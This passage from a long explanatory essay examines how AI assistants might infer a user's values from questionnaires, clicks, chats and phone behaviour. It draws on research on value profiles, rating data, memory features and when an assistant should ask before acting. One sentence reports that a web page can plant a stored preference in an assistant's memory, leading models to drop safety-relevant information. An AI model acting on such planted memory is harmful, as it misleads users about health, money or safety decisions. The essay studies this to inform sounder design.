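As the posts become harder to resist, her sessions get longer and do her less good. In the last row, her thoughtful self foresees this and stops opening the app. The company would see engagement rise steadily until she suddenly quit.

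Suppose Marek also reads 14 posts on average, but he is never hooked and reads only because he wants to. His benefit is 14 × 0.5, or 7, while Ines's is 1. A company that wanted only to make both of them happy could still harm Ines by giving her more of whatever lengthened her sessions. Kleinberg and colleagues leave profit out of their model to show that good intentions aren't enough to prevent this harm.

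Kleinberg and colleagues count the thoughtful self's preferences as the user's real ones. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say an algorithm needs, and click logs can't confirm it. In the model, impulsive choices aren't always bad, because a post can appeal to both selves. But a company has to find out which posts do, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even a small amount of additional data could help. A company could get such data by asking users whether they want to see more of the same, as the Twitter audit did.

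### Written profiles from ratings

The human feedback used to train AI assistants comes mostly from people who are deliberately comparing or rating texts, so impulsiveness should be less of a problem than with clicks. But combining many people's judgments into one reward model, which typically uses the same two-option formula, can hide disagreement between them. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer a warm answer and 40 prefer a matter-of-fact one. With β = 1, the estimated difference in reward is ln(0.60 / 0.40), or 0.41, the same as if everyone slightly preferred warmth. An assistant that maximises this reward will give the warm answer to all 100, including the 40 who prefer the matter-of-fact one.

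*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra et al., 2025) models each rater separately. A language model reads some of a person's ratings and writes a *value profile*, a short description of the values that might explain them. A second model receives only this description and predicts how the same person rated other items. Accurate predictions indicate that the description preserved useful information about the person's ratings.

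To measure how much, the researchers compared prediction errors when the second model knew nothing about the person, had the profile, or had the original ratings:

information kept = (error with nothing − error with profile) / (error with nothing − error with ratings)

For example, if the prediction error were 1.00 with neither the ratings nor the profile, 0.92 with the profile and 0.90 with the ratings, the profile would have kept 0.08 / 0.10, or 80%. Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% in all four of the study's large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxic chatbot conversations and moral judgments. This percentage is a share of the improvement that ratings make possible, not of a person's values. Where ratings improve predictions only slightly, 70% of that improvement is small too.

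ValuePrism, the dataset of moral judgments, is an odd test of whether a profile can describe a person, because Sorensen and colleagues treated each value, right or duty as a separate "rater". Such a rater should be easier to profile than Ines, who has many values and doesn't always act on them.

Profiles were more informative than demographic facts such as age, sex and country in four of the five datasets that included them. The exception was the survey of political opinions, where the demographic facts included the person's own politics. In the other datasets, demographics usually added little. Using both generally worked best, so an assistant that knew Ines's age and job would still learn something from her ratings, and one that had her ratings might still learn something from her age and job.

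For some subjects, a profile seems mostly to record which of a few groups a person belongs to. The researchers sorted raters into groups that shared a single profile, and two groups kept 60% of the information about toxicity ratings and 51% of the information about political opinions. With eight groups, predictions were roughly as good as with individual profiles. The political groups were largely liberals and conservatives, although the profiles had been written without any demographic data. The toxicity groups differed in how much offensive language they tolerated, and cut across age, sex and the other demographic categories. Raters were harder to group by their views on hate speech and their moral judgments.

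The profiles also influence predictions in ways that make sense. Given a prediction and two profiles, Gemini correctly identified which profile had produced it 80% to 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In one example, about whether it is immoral to refuse a vaccine, a profile that emphasised individual liberty led to a 92% probability of "moral", and one that put the collective good first led to a 94% probability of "immoral".

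But a description can make sensible predictions without being true of the person. If Ines rates an insult to a patient as toxic, she may value kindness, feel a professional duty to patients, or just dislike swearing. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values can fit the same ratings and that the model may choose among them arbitrarily. Some phrases in the profiles, such as "profanity tolerance", are also closer to a description of how someone rates one kind of text than to anything she would call a value.

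Ines can at least read a sentence about herself and correct it, which she couldn't do with a table of rewards. The researchers suggest letting users edit their profiles, but they left it to future work to find out whether people feel the profiles represent them well. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, went on to train models on more than 40 datasets to adapt to different people. He reports the best results so far at predicting individual judgments, though better predictions don't establish which values lie behind those judgments.

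### What a choice between two answers leaves out

Someone who picks the better of two AI answers can't explain why, say how much better it is, or ask for something that neither answer contains. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 statements that people wrote in their own words about how an AI should behave. The statements come from PRISM, a dataset in which people also chatted with language models and compared their replies. Participants were asked for two to five sentences and wrote 40 words on average.

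Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached a quarter. But people meant different things by it. Some wanted the AI to present all sides and let them decide, some wanted expert consensus with sources, and some wanted facts that are unpopular or politically incorrect. They might all choose a correct date over a wrong one, but on vaccines or immigration they could choose opposite answers, each believing theirs was the truthful one.

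People also stated conflicting preferences. Of the 15% who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to, 33% didn't, and the rest had mixed feelings. Of the 11% who mentioned guardrails (limits on what an AI will say or do), 65% were for them and 23% against. Among those with mixed feelings about guardrails, some wanted warnings they could override, and one person whose own fiction had been flagged as harmful wanted fewer false alarms. People can't express either preference by choosing between a refusal and an unrestricted answer.

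Many respondents distinguished between what an AI should do by default, what it should do if asked, and what it should never do. One person wrote that it "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". Others wanted it to behave differently for work and storytelling, or around children. A few noticed that what users want may differ from what is good for society.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that binary comparisons can't capture these distinctions, which seems too strong for some of them. A reward model's input includes the user's request as well as the answers, so it could learn "only if asked" from enough comparisons in which some users ask and others don't. "Never" would be harder to learn, because someone who considers a kind of answer unacceptable and someone who finds it mildly annoying both reject it, and each rejection counts as one choice. The comparisons also don't record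 people's reasons, or whether they were choosing for themselves or for everyone. The study didn't train a reward model to test which distinctions it would learn.

The percentages are also approximate. Two people who coded the same sample of answers reached a kappa of only 0.49. The respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers, few of them from the Global South. They wrote whatever came to mind, so someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted.

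People's choices can also conflict with what they ask for. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked the facts in 50 of the conversations. Of the twelve replies that made factual claims, nine contained errors, and in two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show how a model trained on such choices could become less accurate even though truthfulness is the most common request. These users probably didn't want errors but hadn't noticed them, so an algorithm that assumed they knew the facts would misread their choices. By contrast, a user who knew a great deal about Italian comics kept testing the model until they caught it inventing something. An expert's choice and a novice's can look the same in the data, though only the expert's is good evidence about accuracy.

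Researchers could use PRISM to compare the two approaches directly. Sorensen and colleagues tested their profiles on people's choices between replies in PRISM, one of their two smaller datasets. Researchers could infer a profile from each person's choices, then compare it with the instructions that person wrote and with a stranger's.

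## Which method to believe when they disagree

When two methods give different accounts of someone's values, researchers need an independent check to tell which is right. One large study partly provides one. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The same people answered the General Social Survey, a widely used questionnaire on American attitudes, and played five economic games for real money. A language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version) then read each person's interview, survey answers or both, and was asked to answer further questions as that person would. A model used this way is a *simulation* of the person.

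The table sets this study beside the six other cases.

| Case | What people did | What researchers inferred | Criterion | Sample | Were implicit and explicit methods compared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values questionnaire | Rated 57 portraits | 19 values | The order of values that the theory predicts | 53,472 people in 49 groups | No |
| Moral Graph Elicitation | Discussed one dilemma with GPT-4 | A values card | Participants' approval | 500 Americans | No |
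| Two-hour interviews | Talked about their lives and views | Survey answers, personality, choices in games | Answers and choices withheld from the model | 1,052 Americans | Partly: interviews and surveys, which are both self-reports |
| Picture stories | Wrote stories about pictures | Three motives | Questionnaires on the same motives | 6,151 people in 56 samples | Yes |
| Role-playing game | Acted out a response to an online scam | A moral profile about privacy | Ten yes-or-no answers days later | 10 players | No |
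| Everyday chat | Chatted with a companion bot | 19 values | Participants' own questionnaires | 20 people | Yes, but the questionnaire was also the criterion |
| Twitter audit | Used Twitter, then judged tweets | Which tweets suit each user | Whether users wanted to see such tweets | 806 Americans | Yes, but users' statements were also the criterion |

None of these studies checked both an implicit and an explicit method against what people do in daily life. Research on picture stories comes closest, because separate studies have compared stories and questionnaires as predictors of achievement.

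### The criterion problem

Yun and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe an individual's values directly, so they scored their model against questionnaires. A model scored this way gets the highest score by matching the questionnaire, even where the questionnaire is wrong.

Suppose a questionnaire correlates at 0.80 with what people value. A flawless method would also correlate with the questionnaire at 0.80, while a method that reproduced all the questionnaire's mistakes would reach 1.00 and look better. The Twitter audit has the same limitation. It can show that the algorithm's picks differ from what users say they want, but not that the picks are a better guide to what users value.

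One solution is to test which method better predicts a third measure. Park and colleagues did this with withheld answers to the General Social Survey. Predictions based on interviews were 69.4% accurate, and those based on other survey answers were 69.3% accurate. Always choosing the sample's most common answer was right 59.3% of the time. Combining interviews and surveys raised accuracy to 72.8%, so each seems to contain information the other lacks. The near tie slightly favors interviews, since the surveys had the advantage of being the same kind of data as the answers being predicted.

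In the economic games, which were played for money, the average prediction error was 0.29 with the interview and survey combined and 0.27 with demographic facts alone. There wasn't much room for improvement, because people's own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again two weeks later. Still, hours of self-report helped to predict opinions but not these choices, so a method that predicts one criterion well may not predict another.

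Another solution is to give people the questionnaire twice. Participants in the interview study repeated only 79.5% of their survey answers after two weeks, so a good method could predict a person's answers better than their own earlier answers do. Suppose Ines would answer "like me" to a portrait 80% of the time and "moderately like me" the other 20%. Two of her answers would match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a program that always predicted "like me" would be right 80% of the time. If a model that had read her chats predicted her second questionnaire better than her first one did, it would have filtered out some of the noise in her answers. It would not have filtered out lasting self-flattery, which would affect both questionnaires. None of the simulations predicted participants' answers better than their own earlier answers did. Even an open-weight model trained on other participants'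 answers to the same questions reached only 75.2%.

### Separating the value from the method

Agreement between two methods can also mislead. Someone who wants to seem principled may give high ratings on a questionnaire and also talk to a chatbot about her principles. The two measures would then agree because she presents herself the same way in both. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed a way to detect this. In a *multitrait-multimethod design*, researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and compare all the correlations.

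A simple model shows what to look for. Suppose researchers measure how much people value privacy and achievement, once with a questionnaire and once with a language model that reads their chats. Each score has three parts:

score = 0.6 × value + 0.7 × habit + error

"Habit" means whatever a person does with one method regardless of the value, such as choosing high numbers on a questionnaire or being talkative in a chat. If the two values are unrelated, the two habits are unrelated, and every quantity has a standard deviation of 1, the correlations are:

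| | Privacy, questionnaire | Achievement, questionnaire | Privacy, chat | Achievement, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, questionnaire | (0.85) | | | |
| Achievement, questionnaire | 0.49 | (0.85) | | |
| Privacy, chat | 0.36 | 0 | (0.85) | |
| Achievement, chat | 0 | 0.36 | 0.49 | (0.85) |

Two scores for the same value from different methods correlate at 0.6², or 0.36, because they share a value, while two scores for different values from the same method correlate at 0.7², or 0.49, because they share a method. A researcher who had only the questionnaire might conclude from the 0.49 that private people tend to be ambitious, even though the two values are unrelated.

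The numbers in brackets are reliabilities. They equal 0.36 + 0.49 because a habit recurs whenever someone uses the same method again. Scores can therefore be highly reliable even if they depend more on the habit than on the value.

Campbell and Fiske expect the correlation for the same value across methods to be well above zero and higher than the correlations where both value and method differ. The example passes both checks. Ideally it would also exceed the correlations between different values measured by the same method, but here 0.36 is below 0.49. They thought this failure was probably typical of psychological measures. (They also look for the same pattern of correlations among the traits under each method, which requires more than two traits.)

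If people's habits on the questionnaire and in chat were correlated at 0.40, every correlation between the two methods would rise by about 0.20. The correlation between the two privacy scores would rise from 0.36 to 0.56, which would look like better agreement about privacy. But the correlation between questionnaire scores for privacy and chat scores for achievement would also rise, to 0.20. The evidence of a shared value is the difference between these two correlations, which would still be 0.36.

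In one of Campbell and Fiske's examples, researchers used interviews and a checklist of descriptive traits to measure 57 people's attitudes to their fathers, bosses and peers. In the interviews, attitudes to fathers and bosses correlated at 0.64, which by itself might suggest a general attitude to authority. But the correlation between interview and checklist scores was 0.40 for attitudes to fathers and −0.10 for attitudes to bosses. The two methods evidently did not measure the same attitude to bosses, and perhaps neither measured one at all.

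Yun and colleagues collected the scores needed for such a matrix, measuring 19 values by two methods, but with only 20 people the correlations are too imprecise to be useful. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) used a suitable design. Americans completed a 40-item version of the portrait questionnaire and then a 120-item questionnaire about what they would do in various scenarios, which gives each person ten value scores from ratings and ten from choices. But both methods use forms and hypothetical situations, so the same answering habits may affect both sets of scores without affecting real behaviour.

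Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, update the design by correcting the correlations for measurement error and testing the differences between them statistically. They also object to treating method effects as a nuisance by default. In their example, school subjects take the place of methods, and researchers measured students' interest, enjoyment and other traits in each subject. A student can enjoy biology but not physics, so a difference between subjects can be real rather than an error. Similarly, the difference between Ines's ratings and her phone log could reflect something true about her. A matrix can show that such a difference is systematic, but what it means for an assistant depends on what counts as her value.

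### Ines's considered view has authority

Ines rated privacy highly, and eleven apps can see her location. One argument for trusting the rating runs:

1. An assistant should act on what Ines would endorse on reflection.
2. Her rating expresses what she would endorse on reflection.
3. Her taps on eleven pop-ups do not.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, supports giving taps less weight. He sees no clear reason to treat preferences revealed by behaviour as authoritative, since people choose badly through ignorance, addiction or impatience. One alternative he considers is to follow the preferences people would have if they were rational and informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also favours models that account for limited time and attention, and that treat decisions made after longer thought as better evidence.

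The second premise is the weak point. Most people spend only about four to eight seconds on each portrait, so their answers are hardly more reflective than a response to a pop-up. Gabriel's case against deriving values from behaviour also applies to ratings, because he argues that people's existing beliefs can be mistaken, as well as their actions.

A defender can reply that the rating is only provisional. An assistant could show Ines both her rating and the list of apps and ask which she stands by. Her answer would be much more likely to reflect her considered judgment, provided that the assistant didn't lead her to it. That is a real risk, since one participant in the chat study gave up his own rating as soon as he read a model's explanation. Gabriel adds that working out what someone would want if she were informed means correcting what she actually prefers. Somebody has to decide how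 to correct it, and an assistant's developer may not be the right person.

### Ines's behaviour shows what she values

The opposite argument starts from the cost of acting:

1. People who hold a value will give something up for it.
2. Ines could have refused location access at little cost.
3. She granted it eleven times.

On this view, she values privacy from companies less than she says. Gabriel grants that this approach has advantages for AI. A system can observe behaviour without asking anyone questions, and that behaviour could help an assistant respond appropriately in real time.

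But it is hard to show that Ines would lose little by keeping her location private. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) lists constraints, trade-offs with other values, and uncertainty among the reasons people's actions may not match their values. Some of the apps may not work without Ines's location. She may also have stopped expecting privacy. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities can come to want less because they think it is all they are entitled to. Ines may be indifferent for a similar reason if she has never owned a phone that kept her location private. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for alignment, and warns that these preferences can be misinformed or harmful.

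The defender's best reply is to look at behaviour that gives better evidence of what Ines values. If every app worked without her location, she understood who received it, refusing took one tap, and she still left access on for months, her high rating would be hard to take at face value. But this reply gives up much of the original position, because the defender now counts only choices that Ines makes freely and with adequate information. That is close to what people who appeal to her considered view want.

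Her behaviour would also still leave her reasons unclear. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that an assistant needs those reasons to predict which new options she would endorse. She might leave location access on because she doesn't mind companies knowing where she is, or because she wants her sister to be able to find her. If she does it for her sister, she might well refuse an app that sold the same data to advertisers.

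### Both are right about different conduct

Perhaps the rating and the log are not in competition:

1. Ines's rating predicts some of her conduct, such as complaining when a colleague reads her prescription aloud.
2. Her log predicts other conduct, such as how she answers the next pop-up.
3. Neither predicts both kinds better than the other does.

The two-motive theory includes a claim of this form about stories and questionnaires. It also fits Marsh and colleagues' point that a difference between methods can be real.

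This reasoning can explain away any disagreement between two measures, because someone can always say afterwards that they concern different conduct. If the rating fails to predict whether Ines reads an app's privacy policy, its defender can reclassify policy-reading as conduct the log should predict.

To rule this out, researchers would have to say, before observing any acts, which ones ratings will predict better and which ones logs will. They could predict, for instance, that ratings will be better for complaints and choice of doctor, and logs for what people do about pop-ups and loyalty cards. Both predictions would have to hold. If ratings predicted complaints better but neither measure predicted responses to pop-ups, the result would be evidence for only one valid measure. The interview study supports only part of this pattern. Self-reports helped predict opinions but not choices in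 the economic games, and the study didn't identify anything that predicted those choices well.

Even a clear division wouldn't determine what an assistant should do. A reliable forecast that Ines will grant access to the next app is not a reason to grant it for her, because she may wish she refused more often. Some acts also don't clearly belong to either side. If her employer offers her a health insurance discount for sharing her step count, she has to make a deliberate choice about a routine phone setting.

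### There was no settled value to find

Finally, Ines may have had no fixed view on how much privacy matters until something made her form one. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviews evidence that people often construct preferences while answering. Applied to Ines, the argument is:

1. If she had a settled ranking of privacy against convenience, equivalent ways of eliciting it would give the same ranking.
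2. Equivalent ways of eliciting preferences often give different rankings.
3. Her questionnaire and her phone differ even more, since they bring different considerations to mind.

The evidence for the second premise began with gambling. In an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, people considered two bets:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 11/12 chance of 12 chips | 1/12 chance of 24 chips | 9 chips |
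| Riskier | 2/12 chance of 79 chips | 10/12 chance of 5 chips | 9 chips |

About half chose each bet. But when the experimenters asked for the lowest price at which people would sell each one, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic explains that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, usually not far enough, whereas people choosing between bets focus more on the chance of winning. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding by testing 13 possible explanations, including that people behave oddly around psychologists, but people still reversed their preferences.

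Other experiments come closer to values. When people had to choose between cleaner air and a better computer, they tended to choose the air, but they put a higher price on the computer, and 41% reversed their preference in this way. People look for reasons when they choose, and they can find nobler ones for clean air, whereas a computer upgrade brings a price to mind. Similarly, Ines might think about what kind of person she is when she reads the portrait of a private person, but about whether it will rain when she sees her weather app's pop-up.

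In *Beyond Value Elicitation*, De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025) apply the idea to values themselves, which they think take shape as people respond to uncertainty and conflict.

One good objection is that the experiments concern preferences rather than values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* agrees that people construct preferences but says they construct them from their reasons and values. It suggests dividing a decision into three stages, in which a person evaluates the options by each of her values separately, weighs those evaluations against each other where she can, and then decides. Ines could therefore have a lasting concern for privacy but decide only on the spot how much it matters compared with having a working map. Her rating and her log could then differ even if her values are settled.

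Another objection is that the reversals can disappear. Slovic reports that two later studies eliminated them in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. If people had no settled preferences about the bets, they should perhaps have kept contradicting themselves. A defender of construction can reply that people learned a consistent preference in the market instead of discovering one they already had. Ines's situation also lacks the market's features, since she gets almost no feedback about where her location data goes and faces no penalty for inconsistency.

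Stable answers don't prove that people held a value before they were asked about it. People's personality scores in the interview study correlated at 0.95 over two weeks, which is hard to explain if people simply make up their answers. But the same question could also lead someone to construct the same answer twice. A better test is to ask about the same value with a different question or in a different setting.

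If this view is even partly right, an interviewer cannot just uncover Ines's priorities. In a passage Slovic quotes, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic compare people who design surveys about the value of the environment to architects rather than archaeologists. They recommend building people's value judgments deliberately, by going through each consideration in turn. An assistant that did this with Ines could produce a well-reasoned view of privacy, but she should know that the assistant helped to build it.

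### A test with eleven switches

Ines's assistant could collect some of the missing evidence. It could show her all eleven apps, explain who received her location, and let her turn off access without losing any features. It could then record what she did over the next few months.

| If this account is right | Ines would probably |
|---|---|
| Her considered view has authority | Turn most of the switches off and still endorse that decision later |
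| Her behaviour shows what she values | Leave most of them on |
| The two measures predict different conduct | Turn most off, then grant access again when a new app asks |
| She had no settled view | Decide differently depending on how the screen describes the choice |

Testing the last prediction would require showing different versions of the screen to many people, because seeing one version may influence how Ines responds to another.

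The results could still be ambiguous. If Ines turned ten switches off and then granted a new app access the next day, that would fit equally well with ratings and logs predicting different conduct, or with privacy being her considered value and her sometimes failing to act on it. As with the late-night crisps, more data about her behaviour might not show which account is right, or whether the assistant should treat the new permission as her decision or as a slip.

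## Acting on values the user never stated

When Ines's records don't show whether she meant to share her location, her assistant can ask her. But if it checked every email and calendar entry with her, it would save her no work, so it has to act partly on guesses about what matters to her.

### From a remark to an action

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *memory*, which holds facts a user has supplied, from *inference*, which goes beyond them. For example, if someone wants help with an email requesting sick leave, her request is a fact, while the idea that she feels under pressure at work is an inference.

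A system that acts on inferred values needs four steps:

1. It stores facts, such as "Ines asked how to hide the title of a calendar entry".
2. It summarises several facts in a value profile, for example as "Ines keeps her health private from colleagues", ideally with a level of confidence and links to her messages.
3. It adds the profile, or part of it, to the model's instructions before the model answers a question or carries out a task.
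4. It revises the profile when Ines corrects it or her behaviour changes.

The third step involves choosing how much of the profile to use. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) starts from answers to Schwartz's portrait questionnaire and gives each of the 19 values a label, from "Strongly prioritizes" to "Much lower priority". One version supplies the whole profile with every question, and another only the few values most relevant to the question. The second version keeps Ines's love of novelty out of an answer about her pension, but the system must also judge relevance correctly.

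Even a stated preference can cause harm when an assistant applies it too widely. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found that a stored preference such as "keep it brief" led models to leave out information that users needed for decisions about health, money or safety. This happened whether the user stated the preference, the model inferred it, or a web page planted it. In scenarios where the best option depended on the user's values, two models with neutral memory never picked an option without explaining the trade-off. After a preference was planted, they picked one without explaining the trade-off in 80% to 95% of answers.

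### What the main assistants remember

The companies describe their memory features as storing preferences, interests and details rather than values, but the distinction is slight. The features also differ in how much users can see. The table draws on OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Details vary by plan and region.

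| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users can inspect | A summary that may omit details, and sources under some replies | Short files arranged by topic | A summary |
| What they can change | Correct the summary, delete saved memories | Edit or delete each file | Add, correct or delete details |
| Sensitive subjects | Can appear if the user shares them | Off by default, and some never stored | May be used if the user mentioned them in chats |
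| Chats kept out of memory | Temporary chats | Incognito chats | Temporary chats |

Anthropic introduced its topic files on 25 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE. Users who turn on sensitive topics get a notice each time Claude saves something about one of them.

Deleting a memory often takes more than one step. In ChatGPT, "Don't mention this again" reduces references to a piece of information but doesn't delete its source. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a saved memory fully to delete the memory, the chat it came from, and any other source that contains it. It may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Claude's users can permanently erase all stored memories, but TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* points out that a separate setting controls whether Claude searches old conversations. In Gemini, deleting a chat stops it from shaping later answers,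 but if human reviewers have read the chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

Users seldom decide what goes into memory. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users who donated their data. Only 4% followed an explicit request to remember or forget something. The study identified requests by words such as "remember" and "store", so it may have missed some, but not enough to explain such a large imbalance. About 52% of the memories contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure when making career decisions, and 7% contained data in the EU's specially protected categories, most often about health. These two percentages are approximate because GPT-4o did the labelling, and it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on the legal categories. The study covers an older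 list of separate memories, which OpenAI has since supplemented with a continually updated summary.

### When to ask

Suppose an assistant has inferred that Ines doesn't mind colleagues knowing about her medical appointments. Let *p* be the probability that this is right, *L* the loss if the assistant acts on it and it is wrong, and *c* the cost of a question that settles the matter. Acting costs (1 − *p*) × *L* on average, and asking costs *c*, so the assistant should ask if:

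(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

With *p* = 0.7 and *c* = 1, the same inference justifies one action but not another:

| Action | *L* | Expected loss from acting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarding a hospital letter to her ward manager | 10 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | Ask |
| Leaving "dentist" visible in a shared calendar | 2 | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | Act |

A loss of 10 means a mistake is as bad as ten interruptions, so the assistant would need to be at least 90% sure before forwarding the letter without asking.

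The calculation changes if the assistant saves the inference and reuses it. Leaving 20 appointments visible has an expected loss of 12 if Ines never notices, while asking one question covering them all would still have a loss of 1. An assistant should therefore sometimes ask before saving a value, even if the first action is too trivial to ask about. There may also be a third option with little downside, such as marking the appointment "busy".

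The rule depends on *p* being well calibrated, meaning that inferences given a probability of 0.95 are right about 95% of the time. At 0.95, the expected loss from forwarding the letter is 0.5, so the assistant would forward it. If such inferences are right only 60% of the time, the expected loss is 4 and the assistant should have asked. In the month-long chat study, the model was 95% confident about one value it got wrong.

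*PersonaMem-v2* (2025) found that versions of GPT-5 were only 40% to 55% accurate at inferring users' implicit preferences from earlier conversations, which is a further reason for caution. Newer models may well do better, but the pattern of errors matters too. The models relied on what people generally prefer, and they did worse when someone's preferences went against the stereotype. A system could therefore be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident about Ines. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own score for "preference adherence" as 71.3% in 2026, up from 55.3% in 2025, but this doesn't settle the question, because an assistant can adhere to a preference it has got wrong.

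Irreversible acts are hard to fit into the rule. In principle they have a larger *L*, but somebody has to estimate *L*, and Ines can't correct the estimate once her manager has read the letter. A safer policy is to require confirmation for certain kinds of action, such as sending out medical information, whatever *p* is.

Finally, a question may not settle the matter. Its wording can influence the answer, as an interviewer's can, and Ines may tap "yes" without reading, as she probably did with some of her eleven pop-ups. If her answer is right with probability *q*, and a wrong answer causes the same loss, asking is worthwhile only if:

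(*q* − *p*) × *L* > *c*

For the hospital letter, a careful answer with *q* = 0.9 gives 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the assistant should ask. A hurried tap with *q* = 0.75 gives 0.5, so the question isn't worth asking in that form. Asking more questions can make things worse, because Ines takes less care with each one.

### Hidden profiles, visible profiles and questionnaires

An assistant that infers a user's values without telling her requires no effort from her, but she can correct a mistake only if she notices its effects. If the mistake leads the assistant to leave out a warning, she has no sign that anything went wrong.

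An alternative is to show users each inference with its evidence. Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that did this for 18 regular ChatGPT users, based on their exported chat histories. Each participant explored the results and chose one inference that stood out in each of six categories, such as relationships or goals. The tool then added the most sensitive remaining inference from each category, and participants rated 215 inferences in all.

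The 18 participants considered 77% of the inferences accurate, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5. Even so, 14 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, at 1.74, for inferences that participants found both intrusive and surprising.

Some of the discomfort came from mistakes. The system had treated details in a job advertisement as facts about the participant who pasted it, and had inferred a habit from another participant's single request. She wanted to be able to reply, "I only asked you one time." Even among the 166 inferences that participants rated as accurate, they considered 23 not worth the system knowing. One participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no reason for it to remember anything about family.

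These two complaints call for different controls, one that lets users correct a wrong inference and one that lets them restrict the use of an accurate one. Comfort also depended greatly on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 when the AI platform used an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when third parties used it to take actions, so agreeing to a more personal answer evidently does not imply agreeing to a delegated action.

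The 77% isn't a general estimate of *p*, because the inferences were not a random sample and most were about participants' lives and habits rather than their values. Participants also judged accuracy after seeing the system's evidence, which can be persuasive even when the conclusion is wrong. The participants were unusually familiar with AI, and one 90-minute session can't show whether people would keep checking such a list for a year.

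Interviews about AI companions suggest what the companions would need to check before acting on an inference. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), one participant, who was sometimes outgoing, complained of being treated as introverted in every situation. Another had often confided in a companion, which wrongly inferred that this person wanted a listener rather than advice. A third thought that a week was long enough to remember a passing mood. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), based on a longitudinal study of a companion, recommends an editable list that separates users' own statements from the system's interpretations, and temporary states from lasting preferences. The list has not been tested as a remedy, but it would at least show Ines which entries she had never stated.

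A third design starts with a short questionnaire and updates the results through conversation. At the pace people complete the PVQ-RR, 20 portraits would take Ines about two minutes. Suppose her answers put her at +1.0 for personal security, and her later chats suggest −0.2 with twice the standard error. Weighting each estimate by 1 / (standard error)² gives the questionnaire four times the weight of the chats:

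updated score = (4 × 1.0 + 1 × (−0.2)) / 5 = 0.76

The average could hide the real explanation, for example that Ines is careful at home but careless with her phone, so a large gap between the two estimates is a good reason to ask her about it. This design gives the assistant a starting point that Ines supplied herself, and the assistant doesn't have to assume she doesn't care about a subject she never mentions. However, neither Monteiro and colleagues nor Yun and colleagues tested it, and their results don't show that people would prefer it to a list of inferences they can correct.

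### Estimating nurses' values from their work

In *How to approximate users' values while preserving privacy*, Koch, Proynova and colleagues (2013) wanted software to adapt to each user's dominant value without asking personal questions. In preliminary interviews, people were reluctant to reveal their values but talked openly about which parts of their work they liked. The researchers therefore looked for tasks that could serve as proxies for values.

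The researchers analysed questionnaires from 212 nurses at a German university hospital, who completed a 40-item version of Schwartz's portraits and rated 45 nursing tasks. Benevolence was the highest-ranked value for 77 nurses, self-direction for 41 and hedonism for 34, and the other groups were too small to use. The researchers compared each of these three groups with all the other nurses. In the examples below, 1 means that nurses liked a task very much and 6 that they didn't like it at all.

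| Dominant value | Task | Group's average | Other nurses' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Talking to patients | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Self-direction | Checking the medication stock | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Hedonism | Ordering medication | 2.2 | 2.9 |

Fourteen tasks distinguished at least one group, producing 18 significant differences in total. But the researchers made 135 comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, so about seven would have been significant even if no task were related to values. Some of their explanations also look like attempts to make sense of chance results. For example, they suggest that hedonistic nurses like ordering medication because a delivery resembles a present.

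The study also didn't test the step that software would need, from a nurse's tasks back to her values. Suppose 80% of benevolent nurses and 65% of the others say they enjoy talking to patients. About 36% of the nurses in the study were in the benevolent group, so the probability that a nurse who enjoys it is benevolent would be:

(0.36 × 0.80) / (0.36 × 0.80 + 0.64 × 0.65) ≈ 0.41

Knowing that Ines enjoys talking to patients would raise the estimate only from 36% to 41%. Combining several tasks would improve the estimate more, but we would have to test it on new nurses to find out by how much.

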